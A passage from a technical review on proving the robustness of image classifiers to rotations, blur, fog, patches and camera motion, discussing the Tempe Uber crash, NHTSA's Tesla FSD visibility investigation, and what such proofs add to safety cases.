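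$$s \approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s')).$$

This cannot hold for all scenes if the outputs are class labels and "alike" means "equal". A pedestrian can walk behind a parked van in arbitrarily small steps. If every step had to preserve the label, the network would have to report a pedestrian even when none is visible. Seshia and colleagues leave both kinds of similarity open, and say that much work remains on describing and rendering scenes.

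In practice, researchers use a local version. They start from one photograph or scene, let a few numbers vary within limits, and assume the label stays the same throughout. The proof also depends on whether $R$ produces the images a camera would.

### Brightness and blur

For some changes, the rendering function is linear and the perturbation set is exact. Brightening a photograph by $b$ adds $b$ to every value, so the set is a line segment until values reach the top of their range. The 2020 VGG16 proofs also used line segments, but no value in those segments moved by more than about 0.00005 of a level, whereas brightening by 10 levels moves every value by 10. If contrast varies too, the set has two dimensions.

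A sideways shift of up to one pixel is also a line segment. Under the usual interpolation rule, a shift by a fraction $t$ of a pixel gives

$$(1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

where $x_1$ is the photograph shifted by a whole pixel. The values along an edge still change by up to 255 levels, but they change together. In a pixel box they would vary independently, which is why the box had to contain every image.

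Blur extends the same idea. A 3 by 3 blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours, so the blurred image is a weighted average of nine shifted copies of the photograph:

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_9 x_9, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_9 = 1.$$

This is an ImageStar with nine generators. It contains every 3 by 3 blur with nonnegative weights and every shift of up to one pixel in any direction. After VGG16's first convolution, the nine generators would take up 116 megabytes, compared with 1.9 terabytes for a full pixel box. The proof could still fail, because changes this large at the edges would make many ReLUs unstable. A wider blur needs more weights, 49 for a 7 by 7 filter. If only the blur's width varies, one number is enough to describe it, but the pixel values are then nonlinear functions of that number.

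### Patches and occlusion

A sticker or a splash of mud changes part of an image completely and leaves the rest unchanged. A square of 22 by 22 pixels covers about 1 percent of VGG16's input. If the square is a single shade of grey, it can be tested in every position and shade, so no verifier is necessary. It fits in 203 × 203 = 41,209 positions, and with 256 shades that makes 10.5 million images, which a machine classifying 1,000 images a second could test in three hours.

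If an adversary can print anything on the square, checking every possible pattern is infeasible, because 1,452 values can each range independently from 0 to 255 at every position. A verifier would need 41,209 proofs for one photograph, one for each position, which would take 29 days at a minute each. Its bounds would probably be loose because the values vary so much.

A voting scheme avoids this by changing the classifier, as randomized smoothing does. Suppose a network separately classifies 224 vertical bands of the image, each 19 pixels wide and starting at a different column. Bands that run past the right edge continue from the left. The most common label wins. A patch 22 pixels wide touches at most 22 + 19 − 1 = 40 bands, so it can move at most 40 votes from the leading class to a rival. If the lead is more than 80 votes, no such patch can change the result, wherever it is and whatever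 is printed on it. This argument works for a network of any size and, unlike smoothing, needs no random samples. But it applies only to the vote, not to a network that sees the whole image, and a band 19 pixels wide often shows too little of an object to identify it.

### Rotation

When a program rotates a photograph, it takes each new pixel's value from a point in the original that usually lies between pixels, so it interpolates. Each pixel's value therefore depends on the angle $\theta$ through sines and cosines, with a kink wherever the point crosses into a new group of pixels. The rotated copies form a curve in the space of images.

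DeepG, a method that several later tools build on, encloses this curve by finding two straight lines for each pixel, one below and one above its value at every angle in an interval. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe the procedure and a faster version, Super-DeepG. (This is not the Cohen of the smoothing theorem.) For the lower line there are three steps:

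1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles, and find the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Calculate a limit $L$ on how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change as the angle changes.
3. Divide the interval, of width $w$, into $N$ equal pieces and compute the gap at the middle of each. Within a piece, the gap can be smaller than at the middle by at most $Lw/2N$. If this could make it negative, lower the line by that amount.

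For example, if the gap can change by at most 0.5 per degree, splitting a one-degree interval into 250 pieces leaves an uncertainty of 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level.

In the first step, DeepG solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel. Super-DeepG instead uses a formula to calculate the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these, because the best line overall must touch at least one sample. It does this for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. It then adds the lines to the network as an extra first layer whose only input is the angle, so CROWN can bound the network's output with linear functions of that angle.

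Cohen and colleagues tested both versions on 100 images from each dataset.

| Images and rotation | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.6 |

The speed-up is partly due to hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. With fewer samples, Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and certified the same share of images.

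*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) argues that geometric robustness is intrinsically much harder to verify than robustness in a pixel box, because the pixels vary nonlinearly. The formulas are harder to handle, but a rotation has only one free number, so its range is much easier to divide into small intervals. Dividing 60 degrees into one-degree intervals takes 60 proofs, while halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 box would produce 2 to the power 3,072 smaller boxes.

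But splitting does not make up for very loose bounds. FGV, a faster method, encloses each sine, cosine and interpolation step separately and relies on extremely short intervals. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it certified 23 percent of the images with intervals of two millionths of a degree, or ten million intervals per image, the same percentage as with intervals ten times as long. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for FGV, both methods certified about 63 percent in about a second per image.

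The largest photographs in these experiments come from TinyImageNet. For rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images, at 3.7 seconds per image, on the ResNet from the competition, which had no geometric training. It divided the range of rotations into 500 intervals of 0.02 degrees. This network's input is 56 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of VGG16's, so the same rotation moves the corners of a VGG16 input four times as many pixels. Keeping the movement per interval the same would require 2,000 intervals for VGG16. At a minute per proof, that would take 33 hours per photograph, and the bounds could still be too loose. Randomized smoothing can also handle rotations. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, rule it out because they want to verify runway detectors and require deterministic guarantees.

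The rotated images also differ slightly from those of a tilted camera. The interpolation formula treats everything outside the original frame as black. At 10 degrees, this blackens about 7 percent of the rotated image, in the corners, where a real camera would show more of the scene. This makes no difference for handwritten digits, since their background is already black.

### Camera movement

Rotating a finished photograph treats the scene as flat. When a camera moves forward, near objects grow faster in the image than distant ones, and parts of the scene become visible or hidden behind others. Producing these images requires a three-dimensional model.

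The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense point clouds of indoor scenes, which record the position and colour of each point. A program projects the points onto a 32 by 56 pixel image from any camera position, keeping the nearest when several fall on the same pixel. The classifier chooses among 20 labels. Each specification allows the camera to move forwards and backwards or to turn about one axis. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each proved 94 of the 100 instances and refuted 5.

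The permitted movements are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A robot travelling at one metre per second, with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, moves more than 3,000 times the permitted distance between pictures. If the picture covers 60 degrees, each pixel covers about one degree, which is more than 4,000 times the permitted turn.

The movement has only one parameter, but the perturbation set is a pixel box, in which each pixel varies independently between the lowest and highest values recorded for it during the movement. Suppose 20 pixels lie on the edges of objects and each changes colour once as the camera moves. The camera produces at most 21 different images, while the box contains about a million combinations of the old and new colours, and every image in between.

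The 94 proofs still hold for the camera's images if the recorded limits are right, because the box then contains all of those images. But the counterexamples for the five refuted instances may be images that no camera position produces, so they are not evidence that the classifier fails when the camera moves. A tighter specification would use sloping lines, as DeepG does, but this is difficult here because a pixel's colour can jump when a different point becomes the nearest.

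### Images from a generator

A generative network can learn from examples how to turn a clear photograph into a foggy one, a change that no simple formula describes. A verifier can then treat the generator and the classifier as one network.

The competition's distribution-shift benchmark does this for digits. Its generator takes a digit and a short code and produces a changed version of the digit, which goes to the classifier. Of the 792 inputs, 784 are the pixels of a fixed image and eight are the code. Another network estimates the average code for that image, and the specification lets the code vary within a ball around the average. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 72 instances, with 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples. These problems are fairly easy because only the eight code inputs vary and the networks have at most 855,000 parameters.

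A proof of this kind covers every image that the generator produces from the permitted codes, so it covers real changes only as far as the generator can reproduce them. The change in this benchmark is shearing, which slants the digit and has an exact formula. Super-DeepG verified shearing directly and certified all 100 test digits for small shears. The formula also makes shearing a good test of the generator method, because anyone can compare the generator's images with correct ones. Fog does not allow such an exact comparison. If the training pictures contained only light fog, the generator may never produce dense fog, in which case the proof will not cover it.

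Another benchmark comes closer to the rendering function of Seshia and colleagues. Its generator takes an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings, and produces the view from the aircraft for a network that steers it. Each proof therefore covers a range of aircraft positions instead of the neighbourhood of one photograph. Six tools each reported 59 proofs and one counterexample on the 60 instances. The property is that the steering command stays close to a simple linear approximation, so proving it does not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The generator also has only the two numbers for the surroundings to represent all variation in light, weather and surface condition.

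A third benchmark tests whether tools can verify an image generator against the network that helped train it. The generator draws a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the other network uses the picture to estimate that distance. Three tools proved that the two distances match in 9 instances and found counterexamples in the other 12. The proofs show that the two networks agree, which is possible even if the pictures look nothing like a road.

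*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) turns this kind of agreement into a general method by using a second trained network in place of the missing formula. For example, a specification might require the driving network to choose "decelerate" whenever a sign-recognition network finds a stop sign in the camera image. The paper suggests that regulators or inspection bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply the second network. The method can express requirements that no pixel formula can, but if the sign-recognition network misses a snow-covered sign, the specification does not require the car to slow down.

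### Object detectors

A detector also has to report where objects are, which complicates the specification. When a picture shifts by three pixels, a classifier should give the same answer, but a detector's box should move by three pixels too, so the permitted output depends on the input. The taxiway benchmark has a similar dependence. Its network has added connections that carry the inputs through to the output layer, where an ordinary specification can compare inputs and outputs.

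The competition's main detector benchmark avoids the issue by allowing only bounded changes to pixel values. It uses a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in all. The specification requires that for every image within the allowed changes, at least one box still reports the original object with enough confidence. As described, this rules out losing the object altogether, but the detector could still draw its box badly or report objects that are not there.

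α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 instances, and no tool found a counterexample. NNV reported 71 proofs, but it may have used its conformal method here, as it probably did on CIFAR-100, and some of the 71 may then be statistical estimates. Super-DeepG so far handles only classifiers. Cohen and colleagues plan to extend it to detectors, which is what they need for runways.

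## Failures of cameras and classifiers in use, 2018 to 2026

Most specifications for photographs allow only small, independent changes to pixel values. On a road, fog or low sun can change most of the picture at once, and mud on the lens can hide part of it.

### How large the changes are

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists physical causes for common kinds of image damage. Low light makes pictures noisy, and bit errors put stray bright or dark dots in them. Moving the camera quickly blurs the scene, and ice crystals can form on the lens. A classifier can also get a traffic sign with stickers or an object in an unfamiliar pose wrong even when the camera records it perfectly.

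These rough estimates show how far single pixel values can move. An epsilon of 1/255 allows one grey level.

| Change | Assumed conditions | Change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter light | every value rises by 10 percent of the range | 25 |
| Motion blur | a black-and-white edge smeared over two pixels | 127 |
| Fog | a dark coat at half the visibility distance | 132 |
| Glare | a road surface at level 90 turns pure white | 165 |

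The fog figure comes from a standard formula. Light from an object fades with distance, and light scattered by the fog takes its place. If pixel values are proportional to light, a value $x$ becomes

$$x' = t\,x + (1 - t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-3d/V},$$

where $A$ is the shade of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which only 5 percent of the contrast remains. At half that distance, $t$ is 0.22. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has level 30, the road behind it has level 90 and the fog has level 200. The coat then appears at about 162 and the road at about 175, so their difference has shrunk from 60 levels to 13.

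Fog also lowers the largest epsilon at which robustness is desirable. A pixel box around the clear photograph needs a radius of 30 levels before it contains an image in which the coat and the road have the same shade, but around the foggy photograph 7 levels are enough. A classifier that output "pedestrian" for every image in that smaller box would do so even when the coat was indistinguishable from the road.

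### ImageNet-C

Proofs cover every image in a set, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often a classifier is right on average. They define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

the share of correct answers when a corruption $c$, drawn from a list of common ones, alters each image. They contrast this with the accuracy that remains after the worst small change $\delta$. (Their formula for the worst case uses the same $\delta$ for all images. An adversary who can choose a new one for each image does more damage.)

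ImageNet-C is a test set made by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, a network's corruption error is the sum of its error rates over the five levels divided by the same sum for AlexNet, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and a score of 75 means that a network makes three mistakes for every four of AlexNet's, not that it gets 75 percent of the images wrong.

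The table shows some of the results for VGG-19 and ResNet-50, both trained only on clean photographs. The first row is for clean images, and it likewise divides each network's error rate (27.6 percent for VGG-19 and 23.9 percent for ResNet-50) by AlexNet's (43.5 percent).

| Images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | 55 |
| Brightness | 68 | 57 |
| Fog | 75 | 66 |
| Contrast | 80 | 71 |
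| Snow | 89 | 78 |
| Gaussian noise | 89 | 80 |
| Motion blur | 90 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 95 | 83 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 98 | 89 |
| Pixelation | 102 | 77 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 88.9 | 76.7 |

VGG-19 loses some of its lead over AlexNet under all 15 corruptions, and it does slightly worse than AlexNet on pixelated images. This is partly due to how the score is calculated. If a corruption is so severe that both networks get almost everything wrong, the ratio of their error rates is close to 100%, however well VGG-19 did on clean images.

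The ratios also give rough limits on the actual error rates. AlexNet's average error in fog is presumably at least its 43.5 percent error on clean images, and it cannot exceed 100 percent. VGG-19's average error in fog is therefore between 33 and 75 percent. The same reasoning gives 39 to 89 percent for Gaussian noise.

To separate robustness from accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compare how much corruption raises each network's error above its error on clean images. ResNet-50 scores 105 on this measure, so corruption adds slightly more errors to it than to AlexNet. They conclude that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate overall.

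There were exceptions. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but had a lower mean corruption error, at 73.4. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, had a mean corruption error of 62.2. Adding artistically restyled pictures to the training set lowered ResNet-50's error from 76.7 to 69.3. These results are from 2019, so they are weak evidence of how well current classifiers work in fog. They are still relevant to VGG-19, whose design has not changed since 2014.

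A second test set, ImageNet-P, measures stability. It contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. In sequences that gradually rescale the picture, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6 percent of the time. VGG networks were sometimes steadier than ResNets on ImageNet-P, even though they did worse on ImageNet-C. Batch normalisation made VGG-19 more accurate on ImageNet-C but less steady on ImageNet-P.

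### Photographs that nobody edited

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are synthetic. Its fog, for example, is a random pattern generated for each picture, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A network that does well on the synthetic fog could still do badly in real fog.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested many ImageNet classifiers on natural distribution shifts, which are differences between sets of photographs that do not come from editing the pixels. A classifier's robustness to synthetic changes predicted its robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Methods designed to make networks more robust often did not help with natural shifts, and only training on more diverse data helped with several of them.

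According to the paper, such comparisons should control for accuracy on the usual test. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 75 percent on that test to 63 percent on new photographs, and another's falls from 80 to 68. The second network is the better choice for the new photographs, but both lost 12 points, so whatever was done to improve the second made it more accurate without making it more robust.

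*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls testing a classifier against every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, because nobody has a formal description of them all. Anyone who writes a specification for a proof faces the same difficulty.

### Whether pixel robustness carries over

Pixel robustness might still help indirectly, if training a network to ignore small changes also made it better at ignoring rain or blur. A single neuron shows why this could work for some corruptions and backfire for others. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be neighbouring pixel values between 0 and 1, and let

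$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 0.2)$$

detect an edge between them. On a blank wall the two values are equal. Each can change by 0.1 in any direction and the neuron still gives zero, so noise of that size cannot produce a false edge. In clear air, a real edge with a contrast of 0.6 gives 0.4. In the fog described above, the contrast falls to 0.13 and the neuron gives zero, so the edge is lost.

Without the threshold of 0.2, the neuron would still respond in the fog, but it would also respond to noise. Pixel robustness should therefore help with noise, and probably with blur, since removing faint detail has less effect on a network that doesn't rely on it. It should do harm in fog or at low contrast, where only faint detail remains. Real networks can adapt in many more ways than one neuron can, so this example is only a reason to test noise and blur separately from fog and low contrast.

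Adversarial logit pairing is a defence that trains a network to give similar scores to a photograph and an attacked copy of it. Attackers soon got past it, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with it lowered the rate of changed answers by 41 percent on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images. The rate fell for noise, blur, weather and digital changes.

This large effect is evidence that work on pixel attacks has some value beyond those attacks. It does not test the prediction about fog, because the ten kinds of change in ImageNet-P include neither fog nor reduced contrast. ImageNet-P also measures whether a network's answers stay the same from frame to frame, so a network that gave the same wrong answer to every frame would get a perfect score. The result did not involve a proof, and certified training, which starts from a lower accuracy, might behave differently.

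Improving a classifier's robustness to added pixel changes may not improve its robustness to rotations and shifts, or vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites an argument that the two are orthogonal. It also criticises ImageNet-C for including three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusions, shifts or rotations. An average over the 15 corruptions therefore gives noise and blur nearly half the weight, which makes methods that mainly help with those look more generally useful than they are.

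### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what the driving software had recorded. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

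| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
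| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms. It began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

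The car had eleven cameras, but the labels in the table came from radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), so a robustness proof for an image classifier would not have applied. No sensor reported a fault.

Even a proof that the label stays constant would not have guaranteed a correct prediction of the woman's path. Between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, whenever the software kept a label long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as cars and bicycles usually do. A longer record of her positions might have corrected this prediction. But if a verifier had proved the label "vehicle" robust at 3.9 seconds, it would have proved only that an incorrect label was stable.

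A more useful property would require the tracking software to keep an object's recorded positions when its label changes, and to always include the continuation of its observed movement among the predicted positions, whatever the label. Conventional program verification could verify much of this, since the tracking software is ordinary code.

This property could have prevented the crash if combined with a second one, that the car brakes in time for anything predicted to enter its path. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed at 2.6 seconds before impact, and it had about 50 metres left. But a car that brakes for every possible movement of every person near the road could hardly get through a city, so the software has to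 use the observed direction of movement to narrow its predictions.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's estimate covers the combined effect of several changes.

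The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road, not the labels, as the probable cause, and found that her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. Proofs about perception would not have fixed any of these problems.

### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

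The other case involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. It is closer to image classification because FSD relies only on cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the investigation covered 2.4 million vehicles.

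By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns the part of the software that should detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

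Tesla began developing an update in June 2024. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

The investigation was still open in October 2026 and covered about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In July, NHTSA had asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to warn the driver (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the answers to September 23, but the answer on distances was due on August 12 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but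 these findings concern a possible defect that NHTSA has not established.

The distances in the July letter suggest what a useful property would look like. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$, the driver needs a time $\tau$ to react to an alert, and the brakes slow the car at a rate $a$. The system should detect a stopped vehicle at a distance $D$ of at least

$$D \;\ge\; v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

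and if it cannot, it should already have slowed down or warned the driver. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, $D$ must be at least 124 metres. If fog reduces detection to 60 metres, the highest speed that meets the condition is about 18 metres per second, or 41 miles per hour.

This property would have ruled out a late or missing alert, the main failure under investigation. Local robustness would not have, because if a network misses the car ahead in a foggy picture, a proof around that picture shows only that the network also misses the car in every similar picture.

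When strong glare turns part of an image pure white, a scene with a stopped car in that part and a scene without one can produce identical pixel values. A network produces the same output for identical inputs, so it must be wrong about one of the scenes unless it has an output for cases where the image doesn't show enough to decide. VGG16 has no such output and always ranks its thousand classes, even for a blank white image.

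Proving that a monitor detects fog would require a set of foggy images, which the fog formula can define. If everything in the picture is equally far away, the images for all densities of fog lie on a line segment from the original photograph to a uniform grey. If the distances differ but are known, the images form a curve along which only the fog density varies, much as rotated photographs form a curve along which only the angle varies. A verifier could in principle handle either set, but someone would still have to decide the fog density at which the right answer changes from "car" to "cannot see".

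### What pixel boxes can defend against

Researchers who prove robustness in pixel boxes can reply that their proofs are meant for deliberate attacks that nobody would notice, and for networks whose answers change abruptly in response to trivial changes in pixel values, rather than for fog.

Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier withstood random noise but not smaller, deliberate changes. A good score on ImageNet-C, which tests common corruptions such as noise and blur, therefore cannot replace a proof that covers deliberate changes.

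But this attacker has to control individual pixel values. That is realistic for a filter that screens uploaded photographs, where the attacker supplies the file and wants it to look unchanged. It is less realistic for a car, because someone who could alter the data between camera and network would have little reason to limit the change to one grey level, and someone standing in the street has to use paint or stickers, which change a few pixels by a large amount. Nothing in the NTSB's findings or NHTSA's account of the nine Tesla crashes suggests that an attacker was involved.

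The second half is weaker at the radii that verifiers can prove for large networks. The ResNet-18 was unstable, changing its answer in 15.6 percent of small rescaling steps, but even a slight rescaling moves a picture's edges, and pixel values there can change by dozens of levels. The alternating labels in Tempe look like the same kind of instability, but the car was moving two metres every tenth of a second, so the sensors' readings were changing all the time. A proof can rule out a change of label between two video frames only if the second frame lies inside the perturbation set of the first. With an epsilon of 1/255, camera noise at night is usually enough to put the second frame outside that set, even when nothing in the scene has moved.

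## What the proofs contribute to a safety case, 2018 to 2026

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a car or an aircraft has to cover images that no camera has taken yet, but each robustness proof covers only one existing photograph and images close to it. Statistics can close part of this gap. Engineers can also base the argument on the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which makes robustness on single images less important.

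### From a thousand photographs to a population

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 images at random from everything a camera recorded in a year, and a verifier certifies 950 of them. With 95 percent confidence, the verifier would certify between 93.5 and 96.2 percent of the year's images, and the classifier is not necessarily wrong on the rest.

The 950 proofs do not cover 95 percent of the images, because each new image still needs its own proof. The interval only estimates how often such a proof would succeed, just as ordinary test accuracy can be used to estimate how often the classifier is right.

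The interval also assumes that new images come from the same source as the sample and that the sampled images were drawn independently. If the camera recorded only in summer, the interval does not apply to images of snow. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, since they cover only 33 seconds at 30 frames per second, and they are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

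Sampling cannot come close to demonstrating the low failure rates that aviation regulators require. For large passenger aircraft, they expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Even if the verifier had certified all 1,000 images, the uncertified share could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or more than 300 frames an hour at 30 frames a second. Showing by sampling alone that uncertified frames occur less than once in a billion hours would take about 320 trillion images, or 600 million years at a minute per proof.

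The target for road vehicles is lower but still hard to reach by testing. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate still has a 37 percent chance of completing the million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower would take three million miles without an intervention, and showing that the car matches the death rate of human drivers would take 240 million miles without a death. The conditions may also change, for example if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

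These comparisons overstate the risk, because a single wrong frame rarely causes a crash. A safety case can combine several frames and sensors. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are independent, they both miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. But fog can degrade both sensors at once, and consecutive frames from one camera are even more likely to fail together.

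### One item of evidence

People who build verifiers tend to describe proofs as necessary. Kaulen and colleagues write that formal guarantees are essential for certification in safety-critical applications. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) report that aviation bodies advocate formal methods as a means of compliance, the industry's term for an agreed way to show that a product meets a rule.

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report written with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. According to the report, formal methods can help meet some of EASA's objectives for machine learning, including those on stability and robustness. Its practical example is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing for maintenance crews on the ground. The network does not process camera images.

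*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins researcher, outlines a draft aviation standard in which "stability" concerns small changes around training data, much like local robustness. The draft uses "robustness" for behaviour on inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. A proof for a pixel box therefore supports a stability claim, but it doesn't establish how the network behaves near that edge, such as in the last usable light before dark. Nor does it establish generalisation, the standard's term for behaviour on new inputs between the training examples. A separate standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023), lists stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability as the properties to assess.

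Cofer calls perception, which includes image classification, the hardest use of machine learning to verify, because the networks are large and nobody can state their requirements fully. He thinks networks could qualify for the most critical functions only if they take a few well-defined numbers, each with a minimum and a maximum. With so few inputs, a verifier can cover the whole operating range, so engineers don't have to generalize from a sample. His example is a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. A verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

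The objection to treating local proofs as evidence is that they may provide too little evidence about camera images to matter. EASA lists scalability as unsolved. The bearing estimator and the Boeing network show that proofs can support a certification argument, but neither is evidence that they can do so for a network like VGG16.

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want much stronger guarantees. The group includes Christian Szegedy, who worked on adversarial examples, Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia, who worked on formal specification. They define a "guaranteed safe" system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The verifier can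 produce a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of harm.

Without a world model, they argue, a verifier can prove only how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, as it does for local robustness. A world model would make it possible to prove claims about outcomes, such as that a car does not hit anyone. It would also remove the need for a formula that defines a pedestrian, because "no collision" is a statement about positions and speeds. For an autonomous car, their world model would include the other road users, the weather and the time of day, with probabilities for anything uncertain. Monitors would check during the drive that the model's assumptions still held, and if they did not, a backup system with a shorter list of safety rules would take over.

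Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. For example, the engineers of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He adds that autonomous cars, despite heavy investment and obvious demand, do not come with proofs that they will not crash. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

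Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, they argue, and a world model at least writes them down. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step (here a probability, not a radius), then a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

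$$(1 - \epsilon)^n .$$

At 30 steps a second, an hour has 108,000 steps. If the model is wrong once in a million steps, the formula gives a guarantee of 90 percent for one hour. A guarantee fit for an airliner would need $\epsilon$ to be about one in a hundred trillion.

One reader of Dickson's essay objected that it attacks the most extreme proposals and hardly discusses narrower ones, such as machines that provably refuse to synthesise certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

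On perception, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dickson accepts that models can give rough estimates of failure rates, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilities in place of certainty. Both would find an aircraft's movement along a taxiway easy enough to model. The difficult part of the world model is predicting what the camera will see, and several groups have tried to avoid modelling that part.

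### Replacing the camera with its error rates

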